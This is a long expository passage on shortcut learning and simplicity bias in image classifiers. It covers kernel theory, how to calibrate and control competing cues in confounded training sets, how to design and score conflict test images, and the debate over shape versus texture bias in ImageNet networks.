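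The same adjustments worked on photographs. In Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and altered the images, training at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, or when the background was missing patches, colour or fine detail, or was covered with noise. A classifier trained on the output of a frozen ImageNet network was also sensitive to such changes. Experimenters can use any of these changes when the background cue is too easy.

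### The kernel result

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for the direction of the bias. Their theory covers two-layer networks so wide that training behaves like kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from its similarity to the training points. The similarity function, called the kernel, depends on the activation function. The two features have availabilities a₁ and a₂, and their class means are μ₁ and μ₂. The theory describes how strongly the learned function responds when the experimenter rescales one feature slightly.

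In a linear network, the response is equally strong for both features, whatever their availabilities. Hermann and colleagues describe such a network as unbiased. In a ReLU network, the first eight derivatives of the response are equal, and the ninth differs. The sign of the following expression gives the direction of the bias:

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) · (a₁ − a₂)

A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature, and a negative sign means a bias towards the less available one. With availabilities of 2 and 1, for example, a positive sign means a bias towards the feature with availability 2.

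- If both class means are 1, the first bracket is 4 − 1 = 3 and the second is 1. The product is positive, so the network favours the more available feature.
- If the class means are 0.4 and 1, the first bracket is 4 × 0.16 − 1 = −0.36. The product is negative, so the network favours the less available feature, which is now much more predictive.

The change comes where aμ is the same for both features, at a class mean of 0.5 for the first one. By the generator's formula, a mean of 1 corresponds to a predictivity of 84% and a mean of 0.5 to 69%, so a feature with twice the availability would keep its advantage until its predictivity fell to 69%. These percentages are only a guide, because the formula assumes a spread of 1 around each mean, while the proof assumes a very small one. The difference also first appears in the ninth derivative, so it is tiny for small changes in scale. The theorem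 gives the direction of the bias but does not explain why it was so large in the experiments.

A linear network can be unbiased in its sensitivity and still favour the more available feature on a conflict image. According to the theorem, the network's output is proportional to a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂, where a is a feature's availability, μ its class mean and z its hidden value. With availabilities of 2 and 1 and class means of 1, a conflict example with hidden values of 1 and −1 gives 4 − 1 = 3, so the output follows the more available feature. In the experiments at 0.9 predictivity, examples in which the features disagreed could correct the network's weights, but a perfectly confounded training set has no such examples.

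A later kernel analysis, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), proves for one family of data that early in training a model learns a stronger and frequently seen spurious feature faster than the core feature. This agrees with the scatter's head start over the symbols.

### Learning order, data and optimiser

Researchers still disagree about what "simple features first" means. According to *Position* (2026), one line of research finds that networks first learn differences between class averages, then differences in how features vary together, then more complicated statistics. Another finds that they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The first claim is about the statistics of the data, while the second is about the shape of the learned function. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks just learn frequent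 patterns first, and that frequent patterns tend to be simple.

Learning order also affects what the network represents. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the hard feature first narrows the gap between its representations of the hard and easy features but doesn't eliminate it. One reason the gap remains is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent, whereas the natural ways to represent a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

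The size of the training set can change which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A learner that uses rule p on N examples pays

L(p) + N · D(p)

bits, where L(p) is the length of the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions. A short, unreliable rule is cheaper for small N, and a longer, more accurate one for large N. They tested this with handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a watermark, and report that the networks changed features as the theory predicts.

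Under perfect confounding, D(p) is zero for both cues, so the formula gives the shorter rule a lower total at every N, and adding more confounded images should not change that. If the two classes are equally common and 1% of images are exceptions, the easy cue needs about 0.08 extra bits per image. A harder rule that is 1,000 bits longer would then have the lower total above about 12,400 images.

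Paren trained feed-forward networks and transformers on parities of half the input bits, and made the task harder by lengthening the input. There are 252 possible hidden subsets for 10 bits and 184,756 for 20. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could slow a transformer's learning so much that its final accuracy fell. Transformers handled noisy labels better than feed-forward networks did, but handled long parities worse. These differences cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. Still, the results show that difficulty measured on one network may not hold for another.

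The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) adds a misleading pixel to MNIST digits and varies its brightness but not its size, so only brightness changes the pixel's availability. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was dim, because the digit was the more prominent feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned both features at the same time.

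Finally, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation to the true label. Comparing a cue measured at 90% predictivity with one measured at 100% would therefore exaggerate how easy the second cue is to learn.

### Calibrating two cues

An experimenter who wants a fair contest can match the cues before building the confounded set:

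1. Draw images with every combination of the two cues, so that neither predicts the other. Use the image size and number of images planned for the main experiment.
2. Label the images by the first cue and train several networks with different seeds. Relabel the same images by the second cue and train again, with the same architecture, optimiser and number of steps.
3. Record accuracy on new images throughout training. Note how many steps the networks take to reach, say, 80%, 90% and 99%, as well as where they finish.
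4. Compare the two sets of curves, using the spread between seeds to judge whether a difference is real.
5. Change one property of one cue. A larger footprint, higher contrast or more widely separated values should make it easier, while noise, blur or closer values should make it harder.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the curves overlap. Then compare the cues on a second measure, such as decodability in an untrained network, and report any disagreement.

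These adjustments should not use the conflict images, because an experimenter who changes the colours until the network classifies half of those images by colour and half by shape has chosen the result in advance.

Matching the features' difficulty at a single setting is also unreliable, because the measures of difficulty can disagree. A stronger design repeats the main experiment over a range of settings, for instance varying one cue's area from a fifth of the other's to five times the other's, and reports where the network's preference switches. Following the same cue across the whole range is much better evidence of a preference than switching when an object is made 10% larger.

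## Finding confounds left in the training images

Matching two cues for difficulty does not help if the network is using a third cue that the experimenter never labelled. Perfectly confounded training sets are prone to this because anything that differs consistently between their few cells predicts the class as well as the intended cues do.

A network can respond strongly to a difference that has nothing to do with the objects. Du inverted the colours of the MNIST digits 0 to 4, which put them on a white background, and left 5 to 9 on black. The trained network classified digits on white as 0 to 4 and digits on black as 5 to 9, whatever their shape. For example, it classified most 4s on black as 9s. Du also added noise, blur, fog or brightness to different pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Most of these changes made the network more likely to choose one of the two classes that had the same change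 in training. Du made the differences on purpose, but a change of camera or image-processing software between classes could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

### The unlabelled cue in the faces

Scimeca and colleagues found a possible leftover confound in UTKFace. Their networks classified new faces from the diagonal cells perfectly, but neither age, gender nor ethnicity sufficiently explained this accuracy. They inferred that the networks were using an unlabelled shortcut, which they did not identify. Hairstyle, make-up, beards and photograph quality are candidates. An experimenter cannot vary such a feature at random without labels for it.

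The inference is plausible, but the networks might instead have combined the three labelled cues. If a network read each cue correctly in 90% of faces, with independent errors, a majority vote of the three would be right on about 97% of diagonal faces. The network would then be more accurate than if it used any single cue, without relying on anything unlabelled.

With two values per cue, the grid has eight cells, and we can calculate the share of answers that match each cue under different rules. The table assumes that the network reads every cue without error.

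| Rule the network follows | Answers that match each of the three cues |
|---|---|
| One cue only | 100% for that cue, 50% for the others |
| Majority of the three cues | 75%, 75%, 75% |
| Class 2 only if all three cues indicate class 2 | 62.5%, 62.5%, 62.5% |
| An unlabelled feature, unrelated to the three cues outside the diagonal | 62.5%, 62.5%, 62.5% |

The last two rules give the same totals, so the totals alone cannot show that an unlabelled cue exists. The answers within each cell are more useful, because a network that follows the third rule gives the same answer to every face in a cell, while one that uses an unlabelled cue such as hair length splits the cell into two groups. If networks with different seeds split it in the same way, the experimenter can compare the two groups of faces to see what distinguishes them.

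A second result is also consistent with the presence of an unlabelled cue. In the test of basins of attraction, the DSprites networks tended to drift towards colour, but the face networks did not settle on any of the labelled cues. The face networks had only 50 passes through the data, though, which may have been too few.

To test a suspected feature, the experimenter can label the faces for it and choose training faces so that it is equally common in both classes. If the networks' answers to off-diagonal faces then change, the feature was probably one of their cues. If they don't, the experimenter should suspect something else.

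### Features that share the same pixels

Drawn images avoid the problem of unknown hairstyles, but some of their features cannot be fully separated, because texture has to fill a region and every region has a shape. A thin star shows less of its texture than a square of the same width, and dark stripes that reach the edge on a dark background break up the outline. An experimenter can check how well a network learns texture alone by filling irregular blobs with it and using a different outline in every image. High accuracy would mean that the network can recognize the texture without relying on a particular outline.

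Size and shape both change the number of coloured pixels. A square, a circle and an equilateral triangle that are each 20 pixels wide cover about 400, 314 and 173 pixels. A network that seems to recognise shapes may therefore be responding to the amount of colour, and covering more pixels makes a cue more available. Giving the shapes equal areas still leaves outline length as a confound, because at 400 pixels each their outlines are about 80, 71 and 91 pixels long.

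If size is also a cue, the pairing of sizes with shapes affects how well pixel count separates the classes. With a triangle 16 pixels wide, a circle 20 pixels wide and a square 24 pixels wide, the shapes cover about 111, 314 and 576 pixels, so pixel count separates them easily. If the square and triangle swap widths, the square covers 256 pixels and the triangle about 249, so pixel count barely separates those two. A network that classifies well under the first pairing and poorly under the second was probably relying on pixel count.

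Orientation depends on shape in a different way, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Scimeca and colleagues gave squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees the same label, but nearly identical pictures can still have different labels. If the classes divide a quarter turn into three equal intervals, a square at 1 degree belongs to the first and a square at 89 degrees to the third, although they look only 2 degrees apart. This may partly explain why no network they tried could fit the orientation labels.

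Merging the labels can also link orientation to shape. If squares have labels only from 0 to 90 degrees and another shape has labels up to 360, any label above 90 rules out a square. An experimenter can avoid both problems by limiting every shape to the same quarter turn and leaving gaps between the classes, such as 0–15, 30–45 and 60–75 degrees. If orientation then becomes much easier to learn, the ambiguous labels were part of what made it hard.

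In Navon figures, the choice of small letter changes the average brightness. On a grid of 5 by 7 pixels, an E takes 18 pixels and a T takes 11. If the large letters use the same grid, with one small letter for each filled square, a large H needs 17 small letters and a large L needs 11. A large H made of Es then has 306 bright pixels, and a large L made of Ts has 121. With the small letters swapped, the H made of Ts has 187 and the L made of Es has 198.

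An experimenter can also multiply the brightness of each figure by a random factor. If the network still prefers the large or small letter, overall brightness is unlikely to explain the preference.

### What differs between the halves of a joined image

*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls MNIST-CIFAR the standard test of simplicity bias and measures the bias by how much performance falls when the digits are random. The fall is a good measure of reliance on the digit half of each image, but the halves differ in more than simplicity, so it does not show that simplicity causes the reliance.

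One difference between the digit and the photograph is position, since the digit is always on top. *Collages dataset*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the notes to Teney and colleagues' four-picture collages, lists versions with the pictures in fixed places and in random order. Training a model on each version would show whether the preference for the digit depends on a fixed layout, but the notes do not compare the results. Du's images provide better evidence that it does not, because the digit covered the same positions as the photograph.

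The two halves also differ in their colour channels, which are identical in the digit half and usually different in the photograph half. Teney and colleagues converted all their pictures to greyscale, which removes this difference but may make the photographs harder to recognise. An experimenter who does the same should retrain a network on the grey photographs alone. If its accuracy falls, the conversion has also made the cue harder.

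Digits also have more contrast than most photographs, with nearly white strokes on black. Tsoy and Konstantinov scaled the digits and photographs separately, using each collection's standard values, to give them roughly the same average and spread. The digits were still far easier to read from the network's last layer. This suggests overall contrast is not the whole explanation, although Tsoy and Konstantinov also shrank the network's initial weights to 1/32 of their usual size to bring out simplicity bias.

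Training included random left-right flips of the images. These should have helped the network learn photographs more than digits, because a mirrored truck is still an ordinary truck while a mirrored 2 is not an ordinary digit. The flips are therefore unlikely to have caused the preference for digits.

The last difference is the number of source photographs. Shah and colleagues do not report how often they used each CIFAR photograph, so the average of five is an estimate from the size of the set. The same calculation gives five uses of each test photograph, so the 10,000 test images contain at most 2,000 different photographs.

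Repetition is unlikely to explain the preference for digits, because the two digit classes have only slightly more source pictures than the two photograph classes. It could still make the network more likely to memorise the photographs than to learn a general rule from them. But Du used 5,000 training images per class, few enough for each photograph to appear once, and the network still used the digit first. A ten-class set can also avoid repetition. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) pairs each digit class with a photograph class, which makes all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs available.

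A direct test would reduce the digits to a few hundred different pictures and keep all the photographs. If the network still classified images by the digit, a shortage of photographs could not be the reason. If it classified them by the photograph instead, the number of source pictures would be part of the explanation.

### Equal pixels but unequal positions

Wolnitza and Dellen removed several of these differences in their 2019 experiment, in which networks learned the scatter of pixels and ignored the symbols. The two cues had the same colours and number of pixels, and they generated 10,000 images for each class instead of reusing a small stock of pictures. When 23% of the test images had the wrong scatter, a network trained on both cues was 75.61% accurate, close to the 77% of images with the right scatter.

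Wolnitza and Dellen describe the symbols as the more abstract cue, defining abstraction by the number of training steps needed to learn a cue. But the cues also differed in whether position mattered. The class of a scatter depends on where its pixels lie, such as the centre or the corner, while a plus sign means the same thing anywhere. Their networks had separate weights for every pixel, so they could not automatically apply what they had learned about a plus sign in one place to another. The networks may therefore have preferred the scatter because its location was fixed. Repeating the experiment with symbols in fixed places would test this. If the networks then used the symbols, abstraction would be a poor explanation for the original result.

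The cues also seem to overlap slightly. A network trained only on symbols classified 38.69% of the scatter images correctly, with a standard error of 0.30 points over five runs, compared with 33.3% by chance. Clustered pixels may sometimes resemble parts of a symbol. This test is worth copying because a network trained on one cue should perform at chance on images that contain only the other.

Making the scatter wrong in 23% of training images led networks with one hidden layer to use both cues, but this result depended on the number of layers. The table gives the accuracies for networks with 100 units per layer.

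| Hidden layers | Trained on both cues, 23% wrong scatter: symbols | Same network: scatter | Trained on symbols only: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.01% | 77.38% | 100% |
| 2 | 84.16% | 67.69% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 81.75% | 66.54% | 99.86% |
| 10 | 32.99% | 93.36% | 98.97% |

With ten layers, the network stayed at chance on the symbols even though they were now the more reliable cue. The last column shows that it could learn them when the scatter was absent. An experimenter who weakened the scatter without removing it would have wrongly concluded that a ten-layer network cannot read the symbols.

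### Four controls on the training set

Each of these controls requires training new networks, with the architecture and training procedure of the main experiment.

| Control | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the feature values at random in each run | The same feature wins every time | The preference does not depend on a particular pairing |
| | The winner changes with the pairing | Some pairings create an extra cue, such as pixel count, or make one feature easier |
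| Exchange the positions of the joined pictures | The network still answers by the digit | Position does not explain the preference |
| | The network still answers by the top half | The network prefers a place, whatever picture is there |
| Make one cue random and train on the other | High accuracy on new images | The network can learn the remaining cue, so its earlier neglect was a preference |
| | Accuracy near chance | The network cannot learn that cue under these conditions, so the contest was unfair |
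| Remove every intended cue | Accuracy at chance | The network found no other usable cue |
| | Accuracy above chance | The images contain a leftover confound |

Three colours can be paired with three shapes in six ways, and three face features with two values each can be paired in four, so there are few enough pairings to try them all. Shah and colleagues used three combinations of digits and photographs but did not reverse any of them, for example by putting the 1 with automobiles and the 0 with trucks. Adding the reversed sets would show whether the result depends on which digit goes with which vehicle.

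To swap the positions, it is better to train some networks with the digit on top and others with the photograph on top than to mix both layouts in one training set. Mixing makes position uninformative, but the network must then recognise each picture in two places, which could make one cue harder than the other.

The third control should keep the random cue visible, as in the calibration of two cues. Teney and colleagues do this in four training sets of collages, each with one informative picture and three random ones. They use these sets to find the highest accuracy a given network can reach on each picture.

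None of these experiments includes the last control, although it is simple to run on drawn images. The experimenter replaces every object with the same grey disc but keeps the class labels and all other differences in how the program drew each class. For joined images, both halves come from randomly chosen classes. The network may still reach 100% on the training images by memorising them, so only its accuracy on new images made from unseen source pictures counts. With two equally common classes and 1,000 independent test images, guessing usually gives between 47% and 53%, so 60% would be clear evidence of a leftover cue.

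A control that replaces every shape with an identical disc cannot detect a confound that disappears along with shape, such as a difference in area between the squares and triangles. To test for this confound, the experimenter can train a network on discs with the same areas as the original shapes. High accuracy would show that area alone is enough to predict the class, so a network trained on the original images might not be using shape.

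## Making the conflict images

Once the training images are free of leftover confounds, the experimenter has to choose how to alter a cue for the test. Common methods are to swap the cue between classes, randomise it, remove it, or give it a value that never appeared in training. These methods test different things, and some make the image look unlike anything in the training set. That unfamiliarity alone can change the network's predictions.

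### Four ways to alter a cue

The examples in the table use the joined images in which a digit 0 goes with automobiles and a digit 1 goes with trucks.

| Change | Example | Question it answers | What is new to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Put a 1 above every automobile and a 0 above every truck | Which cue does the network follow when they disagree? | Only the combination |
| Randomise | Put a 0 or 1 above each photograph at random | How well does the network do when the digit gives no information? | The combination, in half of the images |
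| Remove | Replace the digit with a black or grey square | Can the network classify by the photograph alone? | The look of the image |
| New value | Put a 7 above every photograph | What does the network do when it has no learned answer for the digit? | The digit |

Swapping is the most direct test of which cue a network has adopted, because every image is a conflict image and both cues are familiar. Randomising gives a mixture. With L equally common classes, a random digit still agrees with the photograph in one image out of L. If answers count as correct when they match the photograph, accuracy on the whole set is

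A = A₁ / L + (1 − 1/L) · A₂

where A₁ is the accuracy on images whose cues agree and A₂ is the accuracy on conflict images. A network that always answers by the digit gets all of the first kind right and all of the second kind wrong, which comes to 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. With two classes, a network that guesses on every altered image would also score 50%. A swap separates these two networks, because the first would score 0% and the second 50%.

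Removing a cue shows whether the network can use the other one alone, but the blank space left behind can still resemble one of the cue's values. The black square in Kirichenko and colleagues' images looked more like a 1 than a 0. Some features cannot be removed at all. An experimenter can remove a red triangle's colour by turning it grey, but any red object drawn in its place, even an irregular blob, still has a shape.

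Giving a feature a value not seen in training leaves the image looking fairly ordinary, but the network may treat the new value as a variant of a familiar one. Suppose a network trained to label red circles 1, green triangles 2 and blue squares 3 labels a purple square 3. It may have recognised the square or treated purple as a kind of blue. Testing purple circles and triangles as well gives a clearer result. A network that uses only shape will label the circles 1, the triangles 2 and the squares 3, while one that uses only colour will give them all the same label.

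### Randomised accuracy, AUC and logits

Shah and colleagues defined three measures for their test with replaced halves. In these measures, S is the part of the image that the experimenter randomises, such as the digit half, and Sᶜ is the rest. Each altered image keeps the label of its Sᶜ part.

*S-randomised accuracy* is the share of these images that the network classifies correctly. *S-randomised AUC* is the area under the precision-recall curve for the same images. To draw the curve, the experimenter ranks the images by the network's score for one class and moves a cut-off down the ranking. Precision is the share of images above the cut-off that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's images that are above the cut-off. The area depends on the ranking and not on the network's classification threshold, so it can capture information that accuracy misses.

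The third measure compares *logits*, the raw scores that a network produces before it converts them into probabilities. A large change in the logits can barely change the probabilities. In a two-class network that converts a score s into the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), a drop from 20 to 10 halves the score but leaves the probability above 99.99%.

By these measures, a network relies only on S if randomising S reduces accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and shuffles the logits between the classes, while randomising Sᶜ leaves accuracy and AUC unchanged and the distribution of logits almost identical.

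This comparison of logits uses the distribution across all images. If a network responded to the photograph's brightness, for example, but brightness was unrelated to the class, new photographs would change individual scores but not their distribution. The comparison therefore tests whether the photograph supplies evidence about the class. To test whether the photograph has any effect at all, an experimenter would need to compare each image's score before and after the change.

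### A network with a weight of three on the digit

Accuracy on swapped or randomised images can make a network look as if it uses only one cue when it uses two. Suppose a network's output is

3 × digit + 1 × photograph

where each cue is +1 or −1 according to the class it indicates. The network answers class +1 when the output is positive and class −1 when it is negative. The table compares it with a network whose output is 3 × digit, and scores both against the unaltered cue.

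| Test images | Output for class +1 | Output for class −1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a pure digit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4 | −4 | 100% | 100% |
| Digit swapped | −2 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Photograph swapped | 2 | −2 | 100% | 100% |
| Digit randomised | 4 or −2 | −4 or 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Photograph randomised | 4 or 2 | −4 or −2 | 100% | 100% |
| Digit blanked (0) | 1 | −1 | 100% | 50% |

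The two networks have the same accuracy on all the swapped and randomised images, because the photograph's contribution is never large enough to override the digit's. A network with weights of 1.01 and 1 would get the same accuracies, although it uses the two cues almost equally.

The logits do show the difference. Randomising the photograph lowers the output from 4 to 2 for half of the class +1 images, while a pure digit network's output stays at 3. The experimenter can also recover the weights from the outputs 4 and 2, because half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1. This works only if the cues' contributions add up. In that case, the outputs for the two kinds of agreeing image have the same total as those for the two kinds of conflict image, as they do here (4 − 4 = 2 − 2).

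The AUC with random digits also shows that the network uses the photograph. The four possible outputs, from highest to lowest, are 4, 2, −2 and −4, from classes +1, −1, +1 and −1 respectively. Half of the class +1 images come first, at a precision of 1, and the other half come third, at a precision of two-thirds. The area is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ ≈ 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a network that uses only the digit. Another common version of AUC, the chance that a random class +1 image scores higher than a random class −1 image, gives 0.75.

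The AUC does not show how much weight the network gives the photograph. A network with weights of 100 and 1 ranks the four combinations in the same order and gets the same 0.83. In practice, some digits are clearer than others, so scores vary within each combination, which would hide such a small contribution. The AUCs of 0.50 to 0.53 that Shah and colleagues found with random digits are therefore evidence against a clear three-to-one mixture but do not rule out a slight influence. The unchanged logits in their second test support the same conclusion.

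Blanking the digit reveals the photograph's influence only if the network treats the blank as nearly neutral. If the network assigns the blank a value b, the output is 3b plus the photograph's contribution of +1 or −1, so the photograph decides the answer only when b is between −⅓ and ⅓. If a black square looks enough like a 1 to give b = 0.5, the output is 2.5 or 0.5, both positive. The network then scores 50%, the same as a network that uses only the digit, even though it also uses the photograph.

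### The cat with an elephant's skin

The choice of test images has mattered most in the dispute over whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by texture or by shape. Researchers tested similar ready-made networks on different images and reached different conclusions.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested how well people and networks recognised objects when cues were removed. The two did almost equally well on colour and greyscale photographs, but networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on line drawings of the edges. The networks may have done worse because they needed texture, or because silhouettes and line drawings look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that put shape and texture in conflict but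 still looked somewhat like photographs.

The conflict images came from *style transfer*, a procedure that adjusts an image until a neural network's activations match the layout of one source picture and the texture statistics of another. The sources were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects often showed many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. All four networks in the experiment classified every source picture correctly, so a failure on a combined image could not come from an unrecognisable source.

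The set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories are the same in 80 of them, which leaves 1,200 conflict images. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

Among answers that matched one of the cues, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

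When the experimenters told another ten people to ignore shape and report the texture, they still often answered by shape. This suggests the human preference for shape is hard to suppress, although it could also mean the textures were hard to identify. In another control, the experimenters cut each texture to the outline of an object and placed it on a white background. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, an early sign that the result depended on how the experimenters combined the cues.

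The training data contributed to the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet that replaced the texture of every photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the label well. When a ResNet-50 trained on these images gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it followed shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% after ordinary training. They also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% of the repainted ones. Tiny patches therefore predict ImageNet labels well enough that a network can classify many photographs without learning the shape of a whole object.

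### Fading the background

Style transfer covers the whole image with texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested whether this imbalance affected the result. They laid a white mask over the background and made it more opaque in six equal steps, from the original conflict image to a textured object on plain white.

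They also changed the task, following experiments with children. A child sees an object with an invented name and then decides which of two other objects has the same name, one with the same shape or one with the same texture. For a network, the three pictures go through every layer except the last, which turns each one into a list of numbers. The network "chooses" the picture whose list is more similar to the first object's list. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists u and v:

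cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This method needs no class labels, so it works for untrained networks and for objects that belong to none of the network's classes.

With the full texture background, an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 chose the shape match in 2% of trials. Every network chose shape more often as the background faded. On plain white, the vision transformers and a network trained on video from a child's head-mounted camera chose shape in about 70% to 80% of trials, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels chose it nearly every time. The ordinary ResNet-50 preferred texture until the background was plain white, when it slightly preferred shape.

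A ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a fairly strong preference for shape, so these percentages do not reflect learning alone. The two pictures with the same shape came from the same source photograph and had the same outline in the same place, so many of their pixels matched, while the textures did not line up in this way. But Tartaglini and colleagues also tested the labelled networks with the original classification procedure and found a very similar pattern, so pixel overlap cannot explain the whole effect of the background.

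A second experiment used smaller objects in random positions, which removed the exact overlap. All the networks still chose shape more often than texture, though by more variable margins. When the objects stayed in the centre, the preference for shape was strongest with the smallest ones. A larger object shows a bigger patch of texture, so its size can change the result even when its shape and texture stay the same.

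The third experiment tests with new values. Tartaglini and colleagues combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures that did not belong to the networks' categories, making 256 objects. The preference for shape was weaker than before, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large. With the objects in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 was close to chance, which makes this the fairest of the three tests. The ImageNet ResNet-50, the vision transformer and CLIP all chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts, so training had made them more sensitive to shape. However, the test measures which pictures a network represents as similar, not which class it would choose if it had learned to name the objects.

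### Suppressing one cue at a time

Tests without conflicting cues led to yet another account. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* criticises the style-transfer images because the textures carried colours and pieces of outline, because they filled the background, and because people answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes. The paper therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left.

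They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same images by clicking on words instead of icons. The table shows what share of their accuracy on intact photographs people and networks kept after each change.

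| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing texture did. The experimenters conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the preference for texture found earlier may have reflected this reliance. Modern training reduced this effect considerably without changing the basic architecture, and CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

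The table's comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks, because the changes differ in strength. On the experimenters' scale, where the original image scores 1, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid reduced the shape score to 0.18, while the smoothing filter reduced the texture score only to 0.52. Accuracy could therefore fall further after shuffling partly because shuffling is the stronger change. That explanation is less likely given their later experiments, where a blur that reduced the texture score to 0.35 gave broadly similar results, though the blur also damaged shape.

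The dispute is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues include any region with the same statistics throughout, even a crowd of bottles. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, texture means fine surface detail and repeated patterns, and the parts of an object count as local shape. A network that recognises a cat from patches of fur and an occasional ear could count as using texture under the first definition and local shape under the second. Both sets of results show that the older networks can do without much of the global arrangement, since the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the experimenters shuffled large pieces.

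The features that networks relied on also varied with the kind of image. ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Even within ImageNet, where local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls were among the classes least affected by shuffling. This supports the view that an ImageNet network's preference depends a good deal on its training photographs.

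### Cues that people can recognise

A conflict image is a fair test only if both cues are recognizable. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* describes style-transfer images that fail this condition, such as a keyboard whose outline disappears under elephant skin. In the paper's experiment, 22 people were asked to name both the shape and the texture in images from the original set. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time.

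People in the original experiment may often have answered by shape because they could not identify the texture, much as people in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments used shape when they could not learn the other cue. Networks showed the opposite imbalance. Across a range of ImageNet networks with all 1,000 classes available, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Most answers therefore matched neither cue, so the conclusion about preference was based on the minority that matched one.

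The experimenters built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 6,000 images from 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. To make a shape image, the experimenters isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline survived. A different group of 66 people identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

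Each image in this set contains only one cue, so the test involves no conflict. The experimenters score a network by the position of the correct class in its ranking of all 1,000 classes:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct class for image i. A correct class in first place scores 1, in second place ½ and in hundredth place 1/100. The preference for texture is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the sensitivities to shape and texture. By this measure, an ImageNet ResNet-50 had almost no preference for texture (0.49), while the same network had a clear preference for texture on the style-transfer images (0.77).

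The two sets also gave different results for the effects of training. On the style-transfer images, adversarial training seemed to push ResNet-50 networks strongly towards shape, while training on images designed to encourage the use of shape had no significant effect (p = 0.181). On REFINED-BIAS, the shape-focused training had a significant effect (p = 0.018) and adversarial training did not (p = 0.489). On the images of Tartaglini and colleagues, none of the five kinds of training tested had a significant effect.

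The experimenters take agreement with their expectations as evidence that REFINED-BIAS is correct. This is somewhat circular, because a benchmark should be able to show that an expectation was wrong. If adversarial training does make networks use shape more, the style-transfer images gave the correct result. The shape and texture images also come from different classes, so an apparent preference for shape might mean that hourglasses are easier to recognise than strawberries. When the experimenters added classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, the differences in preference became mixed and mostly insignificant.

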